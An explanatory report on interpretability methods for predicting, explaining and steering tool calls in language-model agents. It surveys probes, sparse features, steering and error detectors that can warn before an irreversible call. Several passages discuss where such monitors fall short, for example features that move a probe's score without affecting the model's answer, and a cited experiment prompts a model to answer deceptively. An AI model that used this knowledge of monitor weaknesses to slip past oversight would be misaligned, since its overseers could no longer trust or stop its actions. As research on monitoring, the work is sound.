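# Using interpretability features to explain and steer tool use in language-model agents

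## What does an agent do when it calls a tool, and what is a feature?

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with other software. At each step, the model either answers the user or writes a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text, usually a tool's name and its arguments, that the surrounding software executes. Tools include search engines, databases, calculators and email accounts. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, and what those numbers represent. Since early 2026, several groups have used interpretability to study tool calls. They look for patterns in the numbers the model computes before a tool call, test whether the patterns predict the call, and then alter them to see whether the call changes.

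The practical motive for this research is that some tool calls are irreversible. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and executing code as examples, and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes harm that a retry cannot undo. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) points out that an agent's log comes too late to help, because it shows the call only after the model has acted. A monitor that could interpret the model's internal state just before the first word of the call might stop the call. This work requires access to a model's internals, so researchers use models with public weights, mostly with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

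### One step, from the request to the result

A hypothetical agent has three tools: `get_weather`, `web_search` and `send_email`. A user types, "Will it rain in Bergen tomorrow? If so, tell Tom the walk is off."

Before the model receives a user's request, the software wraps it in a scaffold of role instructions, a description of each tool with its parameters, and a template for writing a call. The scaffold is usually much longer than the request. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled prompts in which the scaffold is several hundred tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). It also uses simulated customer-service conversations in which the whole context, including the history, is 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and the model has 16 to 43 tools available.

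After the request, the software adds a few fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply from the position of the last of these, called the last prompt token. Many models, including Qwen3, Mistral and Granite, start every tool call with their own special marker token. In these models, the first token determines whether the reply is a call, which starts with the marker, or a direct answer, which starts with an ordinary word. In a simpler format, the call has no marker and is just JSON, a common notation for structured data. In their synthetic tests, Wu and colleagues put the opening characters of the JSON in the prompt, so the model starts by writing a tool's name.

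The agent now writes, token by token, `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "day": "tomorrow"}}` and a closing marker. The software parses this text, queries the weather service and appends the result, say "rain, 14 mm", to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text. The last prompt token now comes after the forecast, and the agent can reply, search for Tom's address, ask the user for it, or send the email to an address it has made up, which is the only one of these actions that a later step can't repair.

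### Three choices inside one call

In the step above, the model makes three choices: whether to call a tool at all (the call decision), which of the listed tools to call (tool selection), and what to pass to that tool (the arguments). It can get some of these right and others wrong. If it sends an email to an invented address, it has picked the right tool but passed a bad argument, and it should have waited until it had the real address. Over-calling means calling a tool when none is needed or when required information is missing. In an example from *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a user asks to play music on Spotify without giving the song's name or the device ID, and the model calls the tool anyway instead of asking for them.

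Studies define "no call" differently. Shi and colleagues count only replies that ask for missing information, while Gong and colleagues count text replies to requests to discuss code rather than write it. A feature that separates calls from one of these alternatives may not separate them from the other, so two papers that seem to have found the same thing may not have.

Chen et al., Shi et al. and Gong et al. study the decision to call a tool, while Wu et al. study tool selection. Much less is known about arguments. Wu et al. tried and failed to control an argument's value by intervening inside the model. Some models adapted the arguments when the tool changed, but supplying the new tool's name in plain text had a similar effect, so the name alone may explain the adaptation.

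Where one choice ends and the next begins also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If the invented agent had a fourth tool, `get_news`, its name would probably start with the same token as `get_weather`, and an intervention that changes only that token could not switch the agent from one to the other. Wu and colleagues ran into this limit with four tools whose names begin with "get". The decision to call a tool also does not always fall at the first token of the reply, since some calls begin partway through. So although Chen and colleagues rank requests by the probability of the marker at the first position, they count calls in full generated replies when they report rates.

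### What the model computes on the way

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) examined in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has 512 numbers per token, and models that run agents have several thousand. These numbers, at any layer and token, are the model's activations. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, for layer $l$ and token $t$:

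$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Every part of the model adds to a running sum called the residual stream, so a researcher can add something to it too. The later layers will process that addition along with everything else.

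After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of token $i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is its logit, so raising one logit by $d$ while the others stay fixed multiplies that token's odds by $e^d$. In the paired coding prompts of Gong and colleagues, the call marker's mean logit was 32.28 on requests that led to a call and 25.11 on matched requests that did not. This difference would multiply the odds of a call by about 1,300 if every other logit stayed fixed.

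Researchers usually look at the last prompt token, for two reasons. Attention runs only backwards, so only this prompt position has a vector that can draw on the entire prompt: the scaffold, the request and any earlier tool results. The model also computes the first token of its reply from this position, and the call decision usually becomes visible there. Chen, Wu, Shi and Gong and their colleagues all take activations at this token. Tatsat and Shater instead average over the last 32 tokens to reduce noise.

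### The kinds of feature

Researchers use "feature" broadly for any direction or learned unit in the activations that they take to represent something, and this report does the same. A direction is a vector of $d$ numbers. Below, $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token.

The cheapest feature is a difference of averages. A researcher collects prompts that lead to a call, $\mathcal{H}$, and prompts that do not, $\mathcal{L}$, and subtracts one mean activation from the other:

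$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{H}} h(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{L}} h(q)$$

The result is a call direction. Chen and colleagues rank a few thousand questions by the probability of the call marker and use the top and bottom of the ranking as their two groups. Because the groups contain different questions, the average may also pick up other differences. They reduce this risk by mixing several kinds of task. Gong and colleagues instead use 300 pairs of coding prompts that differ only in one verb, such as "write" against "discuss". This isolates the effect of the verb but covers a narrow set of prompts.

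For tool selection, the counterpart is the tool vector, the average activation over a few requests that need one particular tool. Wu and colleagues use two or three requests per tool. Subtracting the `get_weather` vector from the `web_search` vector gives the direction from `get_weather` to `web_search`.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations:

$$p(\text{call} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

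Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned weights $w$ also form a direction. Training requires labelled examples and moves $w$ towards the direction that best separates their labels, which the model may or may not use.

All of these features start from a question the researcher already has, whereas sparse features start from the activations alone. Sparse features address the problem that individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If only a few features are present at any moment, a second, wider network might separate them.

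The standard form of that second network is the sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues write it as

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder expands $h$ into a longer list $z$, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these, and training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. Each entry of $z$ is one unit, or sparse feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues use $8d$ units with $d/32$ of them active, so a model with 2,048 numbers per token would get 16,384 units, with 64 active at once. Older versions, such as Cunningham and colleagues', have no fixed $K$ and instead penalise total activity.

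A transcoder has almost the same architecture and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty on $z$ keeps most units inactive. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point, while a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so a researcher can trace which earlier units feed which later ones. Gong and colleagues therefore use transcoders to study how a call direction forms.

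A crosscoder takes in several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it, for activations $a^l$ at each layer $l$, as

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

One unit can then represent something that persists through many layers, whereas separate autoencoders would find it again at each layer. But *fmxcoders* (2026), which proposes a modified crosscoder, found that only one or two layers on average effectively drive a unit in a standard crosscoder.

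These units have no built-in labels, so researchers look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and try to find a common theme. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind and found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder units and 38 of 50 random autoencoder units. A label such as "tool not needed" is therefore a person's or another model's summary of examples, and it can be wrong.

### Reading, patching, ablating and steering

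Researchers do four things with a feature once they have it. The first, reading, leaves the model alone and measures how strongly the feature is present. For a direction, with $\hat{v} = v/\|v\|$, the score is

$$s = h \cdot \hat{v}$$

Wu and colleagues score each tool by the cosine similarity between $h$ and its tool vector, and pick the closest tool. For a sparse feature, the score is the unit's own activation $z_j$. Reading can show that the activations carry information about the coming call, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses that information.

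Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose one prompt asks the invented agent to look up tomorrow's weather in Bergen, which leads to a call, and a second asks it to discuss the same weather, which does not. The researcher runs the first prompt $x^c$ and saves its activations, then runs the second prompt $x^*$ with the activation at one layer $l$ and position $q$ overwritten:

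$$\tilde{h}_q^{(l)}(x^*) = h_q^{(l)}(x^c)$$

If the second prompt now produces a call, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric. For example, if the agent calls a tool only when one component detects a request for current facts and another detects a suitable tool, restoring either component alone doesn't produce the call, but damaging either one prevents it. Patching also tests only the differences between the two prompts, so it can't show the effect of anything they share, such as the scaffold.

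Ablation removes a feature. For a direction, and for a sparse feature with decoder column $d_j$, the formulas are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}, \qquad h' = h - z_j\, d_j$$

If a model stops calling a tool when a researcher sets one of its components, such as a feature, to zero, the calls depended on that component. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so some researchers substitute the feature's average value, which Heimersheim and Nanda call slightly more principled. The conclusion also depends on what the researcher re-runs afterwards. Tatsat and Shater set sparse features to zero and then re-ran their probe rather than the model, and they say this tests the monitor's readout but does not establish what controls the agent's call.

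Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards a call and a negative one pushes away. When the direction is a difference of averages, $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation by exactly the mean gap between the two groups. Chen and colleagues add the direction at every token, while Wu and colleagues add it once, at the last prompt token. Steering can show that a push of a given strength along the direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model ordinarily moves along that direction by itself. Gong and colleagues say they "remove" the call direction when they subtract the whole average difference, but this is steering with $\alpha = -1$, which subtracts a fixed amount however much was there to begin with.

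Any large enough change to a model's activations may disturb its behavior, so careful researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction of equal length. In one test on Qwen3-8B, adding the call direction at layer 24 produced a tool call on every prompt that asked for discussion, and a random direction of the same length did so on 18.7% of them.

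## Can a coming tool call be read from the model's activations?

How well a monitor can read a coming tool call depends on what it should predict. Researchers have used three targets: what the task needs, what the model goes on to do, and whether the model's own call is wrong. Suppose the hypothetical agent gets the question about rain in Bergen and calls `web_search`, but the dataset's reference answer is `get_weather`. A readout of need should return `get_weather`, a readout of behaviour should return `web_search`, and an error detector should flag the call as wrong.

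When a model is good at its task, whether it calls a tool usually matches whether the request needs one, so a readout that tracks either will appear to predict the other. They differ on the model's mistakes, which are the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

### Which tool a request needs

The simplest method, used by Wu and colleagues, is to pick the tool whose vector is closest to the model's activations. On their own list of 15 tools, this gave the right tool in all 30 trials on each of three models. However, each request clearly fit one tool, as in "What is the weather in Tokyo?"

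Wu and colleagues ran a harder test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool calls. Each request comes with a short list of candidate tools, about four on average. They built the tool vectors from last-layer activations, always leaving out the request under test. They scored the readout against the tool that the dataset gives as correct, whatever the model itself would have called. The readout found that tool for 74% of requests on Gemma 3 4B, 66% on Gemma 3 12B and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. Letting the same models write their calls was more accurate, with the right tool named 92%, 95% and 90% of the time.

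Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, show the opposite pattern. Gemma 3 4B base wrote the right tool name for only 3% of requests, but the readout found it for 75%. For Llama 3.1 8B base, the figures were 10% and 82%. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that pretraining forms the representation of the right tool and that instruction tuning later connects it to the output.

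The revised version adds a control that undercuts this. Wu and colleagues gave the request, without the tool list or any activations from the language model, to BGE-small, a small text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector. Matching its vectors in the same way found the right tool for 81% of 150 requests, about as good as the best base model and better than all three instruction-tuned ones. So the activations may contain the label only because they contain the topic of the request. The failure to write the call is also not general, since Qwen 3 4B base named the right tool for 58% of requests, and for 80% once the prompt supplied the opening of the JSON.

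Topic is less help when the candidate tools are similar, so a readout of the model's own choice could do better than a text encoder there, but the evidence is mixed at best. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools per request, the closest-vector readout scored 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, 72% on Gemma 3 4B and 43% on Qwen 3 4B, against 75% for the text encoder. A trained linear classifier did better than the closest-vector readout on all three models, but it beat the encoder by a few points at most and reached only 57% on Qwen.

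### Whether a step needs a tool, and how risky the next action is

Tatsat and Shater ask a coarser question at every step of a longer task. They want to know whether the step needs a tool and, if so, how consequential the next action is. Their data come from a function-calling dataset that NVIDIA released with its Nemotron models. They cut each recorded trajectory into decision points and give the model the conversation up to each point, without the step's own output. They take the label from the next action in the reference trajectory, so it again reflects what the task required.

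For each decision point, they pass the activations through public sparse autoencoders at six layers of GPT-OSS 20B and four layers of Gemma 3 27B. They join the resulting features into one list and keep the 200 for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma that best separate the classes. A probe on these features gives the probability that the step needs a tool. A second classifier sorts steps that do need one into low, medium or high risk.

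The classifier correctly predicted whether a tool was needed on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The two classes are almost equal in size, so always guessing the same one would be right about 51% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about tool need, but the classifier is far from reliable. On GPT-OSS, it missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that did not.

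The risk classifier looks stronger, with accuracies of 90.3% on GPT-OSS and 88.5% on Gemma, but mainly because most of the data is low-risk. Tatsat and Shater use keywords to label read-only lookups as low-risk, contained writes such as creating a file as medium-risk, and actions such as logging in, sending email or executing code as high-risk. This puts 920 of the 968 distinct tools in the low tier. On GPT-OSS, 876 of the 987 test steps are low-risk, so always predicting "low" would score 88.8%, 1.5 points below the classifier. The classifier found 24 of the 42 medium-risk steps on GPT-OSS and 21 of 45 on Gemma. Errors on high-risk steps matter more to an operator, and it labelled 17 of the 69 high-risk steps as low-risk on GPT-OSS and 21 of 89 on Gemma.

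Part of this weakness comes from the sparse features. When Tatsat and Shater trained the same kind of classifier on the raw activations, accuracy on tool need rose to 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma, and accuracy on risk rose to 94.0% and 96.3%. The test sets differ slightly in size, but not enough to explain the gaps. They keep the sparse version because an auditor can inspect which features led to a warning. These accuracies don't show whether those features affect the call.

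### The same probes on another benchmark

Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes to multi-turn BFCL tasks without retraining them or adjusting any threshold. The sparse classifier for tool need agreed with the reference on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. A rule that always answered "tool needed" would score about 88%, level with the probe on GPT-OSS and ten points above the probe on Gemma, so the apparent improvement on the original data may not be real. This baseline can be worked out from the models' own behaviour. Gemma skipped 0.2% of needed calls and called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that needed none, but agreed with the reference on 87.6% of all steps. GPT-OSS skipped 10.8% of needed calls, called a tool on 56.3% of the steps that needed none, and agreed on 83.6% of all steps. From either model's rates, only about 12% of the steps need no tool.

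The risk classifier transferred worse. It agreed with the reference tier on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma, and using raw activations raised agreement only to about 52%. In one trading episode, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high-risk. This was correct for placing the order but not for looking up the order's details and the account balance, which only read data. The probe may have been detecting the topic of the conversation rather than the risk of each step, though one episode isn't enough to establish that.

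### Need or behaviour?

A probe trained on reference answers could still end up tracking what the model is about to do. The results of Tatsat and Shater allow a rough check. They replayed 760 held-out Nemotron episodes with GPT-OSS and recorded its actual calls. The model skipped the call on 34.2% of the steps that needed a tool. The probe still signalled a need on about 258 of these 343 skipped steps, or 75%, compared with 74% of all steps that needed a tool. This suggests that the probe follows the task more than the model's coming action. It is therefore useful for catching omissions, as Tatsat and Shater recommend, but poor at forecasting the call. They only compared kinds of probe with each other, so it remains open whether a classifier that read the transcript as plain text would catch the same omissions.

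In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which tool a model actually called, using the activation just before the tool name. They collected the activations by running models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. All the tools serve the same airline domain, so broad topic can't distinguish them. With five to nine tools to distinguish, the classifier was right for 61% of calls on Gemma 3 4B and 89% on Qwen 3 14B, with three other models in between. Always guessing the most frequent tool would have scored at most 57%, and using random numbers instead of activations gave 18% to 42%.

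They also replaced the tool names with arbitrary tags such as `act_A` and trained a classifier under one assignment of tags. It worked equally well under a different assignment, so it was not just recognising names. The test sets are small, with 24 to 59 calls per model in the renaming test, and the controls are shuffled labels and noise. A classifier trained on the text of the conversation would have been a stronger baseline.

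### Whether the call is wrong

A readout has the most practical value for detecting errors, because the model's output doesn't show whether it chose the right tool. The model is more likely to call the wrong tool when a request's activation $h$ is almost equally similar to two tool vectors. Wu and colleagues use their existing tool vectors to compute a warning signal, the gap between the two highest similarities, $g = \cos(h, \bar h_{1}) - \cos(h, \bar h_{2})$, where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$ are the two closest tool vectors.

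They measure it with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong call as riskier than a random correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A call is wrong if the model named a different tool from the one the dataset requires. On BFCL, the gap reached an AUROC of 0.76 on Gemma 3 4B, 0.78 on Gemma 3 12B, 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 on Qwen 3 4B. These estimates are imprecise because each model made only 13 to 61 wrong calls among roughly 450 to 500. The 95% interval for Gemma 3 12B, for example, runs from 0.64 to 0.90. They also left out replies that contained no recognisable tool name, so the results don't cover malformed calls.

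Wu and colleagues set no threshold, but they calculated afterwards what withholding calls would have achieved. On Gemma 3 4B, withholding the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have stopped 15 of the 20 errors, but also more than 130 correct calls. On Qwen 3 4B, the same policy would have stopped 43% of the errors and lowered the error rate among the remaining calls only from 13.4% to 11.0%.

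Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, read the activations later, when the model has written the whole call but the software has not yet executed it. This is still early enough to stop an email. They take last-layer activations at the first token of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing token, and join them:

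$$z = \Big[\, h_{\text{name}}\,;\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \text{args}} h_t\,;\; h_{\text{end}} \,\Big]$$

A small neural network with one hidden layer turns $z$ into a probability that the call is wrong. To label calls, Healy and colleagues remove the reference call from a conversation, let the model write its own, and mark it wrong if the tool or the arguments differ from the reference. This amounts to matching text, so an equivalent call in a different form can count as an error, a limitation they acknowledge. The conversations cover calculations in areas such as personal finance, health and online shopping.

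The detector's accuracy was 86% on GPT-OSS 20B, 73% on Llama 3.1 8B and 74% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Labeling every call correct would have scored 76%, 57% and 83%, so the detector did worse than that baseline on Qwen, where about two in three of the calls it flagged as wrong were correct. On GPT-OSS it caught 53% of the wrong calls. Healy and colleagues describe a test set of 20% of the data, but their detailed results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411 examples, which may include training data.

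*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Healy also worked on, gives a firmer test. It draws on the same source of conversations and reads the same three positions, but at eight layers instead of one, and no prompt template appears in both training and test data. Across seven models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. On harder BFCL requests, which call for several tools at once, it fell to 0.90 on Llama 3B, 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.68 on Llama 8B. Detectors built from attention patterns alone did about as well on most models. Combining them with the probe did not help, which suggests that both kinds of detector pick up much the same errors.

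### What activations add to the text and the probabilities

The request text is the simplest baseline for any activation readout, and so far it has predicted whether a tool is needed as well as the activations have. Wu and colleagues tested whether the activations also reflect which tools are available. They kept each request fixed and deleted the tool it needed from the list in the prompt. Across three models and 15 requests each, the model then named another listed tool in 35 cases. The last-layer activation after the deletion predicted that replacement in 22 of the 35, while the activation from before the deletion predicted it in only 7. The activation therefore reflects the available tools as well as the request. A text encoder that also read the tool list might close some of the gap with the activations.

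The output probabilities are hard to beat for predicting the model's next word, so someone who wants to know which tool name the model is about to start writing can look at its highest-scoring token. At earlier layers, tool vectors can identify the tool more often. Wu and colleagues compared them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. At layer 28 of Qwen 3 4B base, the tool vectors found the required tool for 61% of BFCL requests and the logit lens for 28%. At the last layer, both scored 62%.

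The most useful comparison is on errors. Wu and colleagues compared the gap with three signals from output probabilities: the margin between the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, the probability of the name the model wrote, and the margin between the complete names of the two most likely tools.

| Model | Wrong calls | Gap between tool vectors | First-token margin | Probability of written name | Full-name margin |
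|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The gap is clearly better than the first-token margin on three models. It has no reliable advantage over the full-name margin on any of them, and it scores lower on both Gemma models. But it takes only about 0.05 milliseconds to compute once the model has processed the prompt, while scoring every candidate's full name takes 138 to 446 milliseconds, more than twice as long as processing the prompt. On this benchmark, then, the activations offer a faster way to get a warning that the probabilities could also give.

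Noël and colleagues claim a much larger advantage for their probe. On the five models where they report output-based signals, token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.67, far below their probe's. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong calls tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. Agreement among five sampled answers per request predicted wrong calls no better than chance on four of the models. On Gemma, the samples agreed more when the call was wrong.

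Healy and colleagues found nearly the reverse about sampling. Asking the model three times and checking whether its calls agreed identified wrong calls with 94% to 95% accuracy, and nearly every call this method flagged was wrong. They report higher recall for their probe, but their figure of 0.86 for GPT-OSS averages over correct and wrong calls. On the wrong calls alone, the probe caught 53% and sampling caught 79%. Sampling also caught more on Llama, 73% against 61%, and the probe caught more only on Qwen, 62% against 45%. The two papers use different models, numbers of samples and ways of deciding that a call is wrong, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation, so a probe could be worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate. It is still disputed how much accuracy an operator would lose or gain by using one.

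## Does a feature that predicts a tool call cause it?

An operator who only wants a warning does not need to know why a feature predicts tool calls. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a probe that finds only a correlation can be good enough if the correlation also holds on the data where people will use the probe. Explaining or controlling a call requires a feature that causes it. If the model makes the call for some other reason, changing the feature will not change the call, and an auditor who cites the feature will give the wrong explanation.

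### How a feature can predict a call without causing it

A feature that predicts a tool call may track the topic or wording of the request. People tend to need a calculator when their messages contain numbers, so a feature that responds to digits will predict calculator calls even if it has no effect on them. Wu and colleagues could not rule this out for their tool vectors, because a text encoder that saw only the request did about as well as the vectors.

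Paired requests can test whether a readout depends only on the numbers in a request. "What is 4,817 × 392?" needs a calculator and "Write 4,817 × 392 in words" does not, though both contain the same numbers. A readout that depends only on the numbers gives the same answer to both, so it can be right on at most half of such requests. Sion (2026) proves this bound in *Before the Choice* for pairs of artificial environments that share everything a simpler explanation could use. Accuracy well above 50% would rule out the numbers alone as the explanation, but not other differences in wording.

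The feature may also be a by-product of the decision to call a tool. Suppose the call is determined by layer 20, and later layers prepare the marker and the tool's name. A unit in layer 30 that responds to this preparation would predict the call almost perfectly, but deleting it might change nothing. Measuring the feature before the first output token does not rule this out because, as Sion points out, the response may already be determined by then.

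Finally, a probe may use information that the model does not. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers, computes three hidden values, and weights them to produce its output:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (i+j,\;\; i+j+k,\;\; k), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2 + 0\cdot h_3$$

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on $h_1$ recovers $i+j$ without error, but the output weight on $h_1$ is zero, so changing the 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

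A probe can also succeed by inferring its target from other information. Sion tested whether a language model's activations contain the path it did not choose in a rule-based environment. In one exploratory test, the chosen option determined the target, so a probe could succeed by elimination. An agent with only two tools presents the same problem, because a probe that detects the called tool also identifies the other one. When Sion built matched environments that removed this shortcut, probe accuracy was 52.1%, not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks the information, since the probe may have failed to find it.

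Researchers who study grammar in language models ran into these problems earlier. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that removed information such as parts of speech from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Information that a probe could decode accurately did not always matter much for that task.

### Two features with the same accuracy

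Suppose a researcher runs an agent on 200 requests, 100 of which end in a calculator call. Features F and G are each on or off at the last prompt token. The researcher deletes each feature in turn and reruns the model.

| Feature | On, among the 100 calls | On, among the 100 other requests | Accuracy | Calls left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 10 | 90% | 98 |
| G | 90 | 10 | 90% | 15 |

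Deleting a feature can only change runs in which it is on, so at most 90 calls could disappear. Deleting F removed 2 of those 90, and deleting G removed 85. Testing more requests would have made the estimate of the 90% accuracy more precise, but would not have revealed this difference.

Neither result is conclusive. Another feature may carry the same information as F and make up for its loss, and deleting G may have damaged the model in some general way. The researcher should at least delete an unrelated feature of similar strength and check that the agent's other answers stay the same.

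A feature can also cause tool calls without predicting them. Suppose a feature H represents the fact that the prompt lists a calculator, and is on for all 200 requests. It predicts calls no better than chance, yet deleting it might stop every call. Tatsat and Shater's method cannot find a feature like H because it selects features by how well they separate steps that need a tool from steps that don't.

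Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between prediction and cause in a real model, though not for tool calls. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply True or False. A published probe could separate true statements from false ones at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the sparse features at that layer in two ways:

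$$c_i = w^\top d_i, \qquad A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\right|\right]$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, $z_i$ is its activation, and $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". A large $|c_i|$ means the feature can move the probe's score, while a large $A_i$ means a small change in the feature would move the model's answer. The two lists shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

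Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the running model. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so a feature can strongly affect a monitor's score while having little effect on the model's answers.

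The size of the gap is less certain. With the features ranked on half of the data and removed on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18%, but that doesn't mean the features most aligned with the probe produce this effect. These results all come from one probe at one layer of one model.

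### The features behind the tool-need probe

Tatsat and Shater list the sparse features that contributed most to their tool-need probe. For GPT-OSS, four of the top five have labels about numbers, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "coordinates, measurements". The fifth is "legal and formal language". For Gemma, the labels include "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "professional training, evaluative terms". None of these labels mentions tools or missing information.

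The labels are consistent with the features tracking topic. Both of the Nemotron conversations that Tatsat and Shater show in detail are about money, one about company accounts and the other about buying Bitcoin. If many steps that need a tool involve numbers, a feature for numbers will predict that need. But topic probably doesn't explain all of the probe's predictions. In the conversation about company accounts, the probe's probability fell from 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement to 0.20 at the next step, when the subject was the same but no new call was needed. By that step the prompt may have ended with a tool's result instead of a question, and the probe could be responding to that difference. Tatsat and Shater present the conversation as an illustration, not an evaluation.

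All five of Gemma's top features for predicting risk concern passwords or logging in. Tatsat and Shater take this as a sign that the probe detects how consequential the next action is. But they assigned the high-risk label by keyword, to tools with names such as `modifypassword` and `getusertoken`, so a probe that only recognised conversations about accounts would also have top features like these.

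The top features' effect on the probe's predictions was tested by setting some of them to zero and re-running the probe on ten held-out steps per model. On GPT-OSS, removing ten features flipped 4 of the 10 predictions and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. On Gemma, removing 50 or 100 features flipped none, and removing 200 flipped 1 of 10. Removing random features had almost no effect.

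This experiment never touches the model's reply. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j z_j,$$

so setting a group of features $S$ to zero changes the left side by exactly $-\sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j$. The result follows from the probe's weights and the recorded activations, and would be the same if the model ignored every one of these features. It can show how concentrated the probe is. GPT-OSS's probe seems to depend on fewer features than Gemma's, although ten steps per model are too few to be confident about that.

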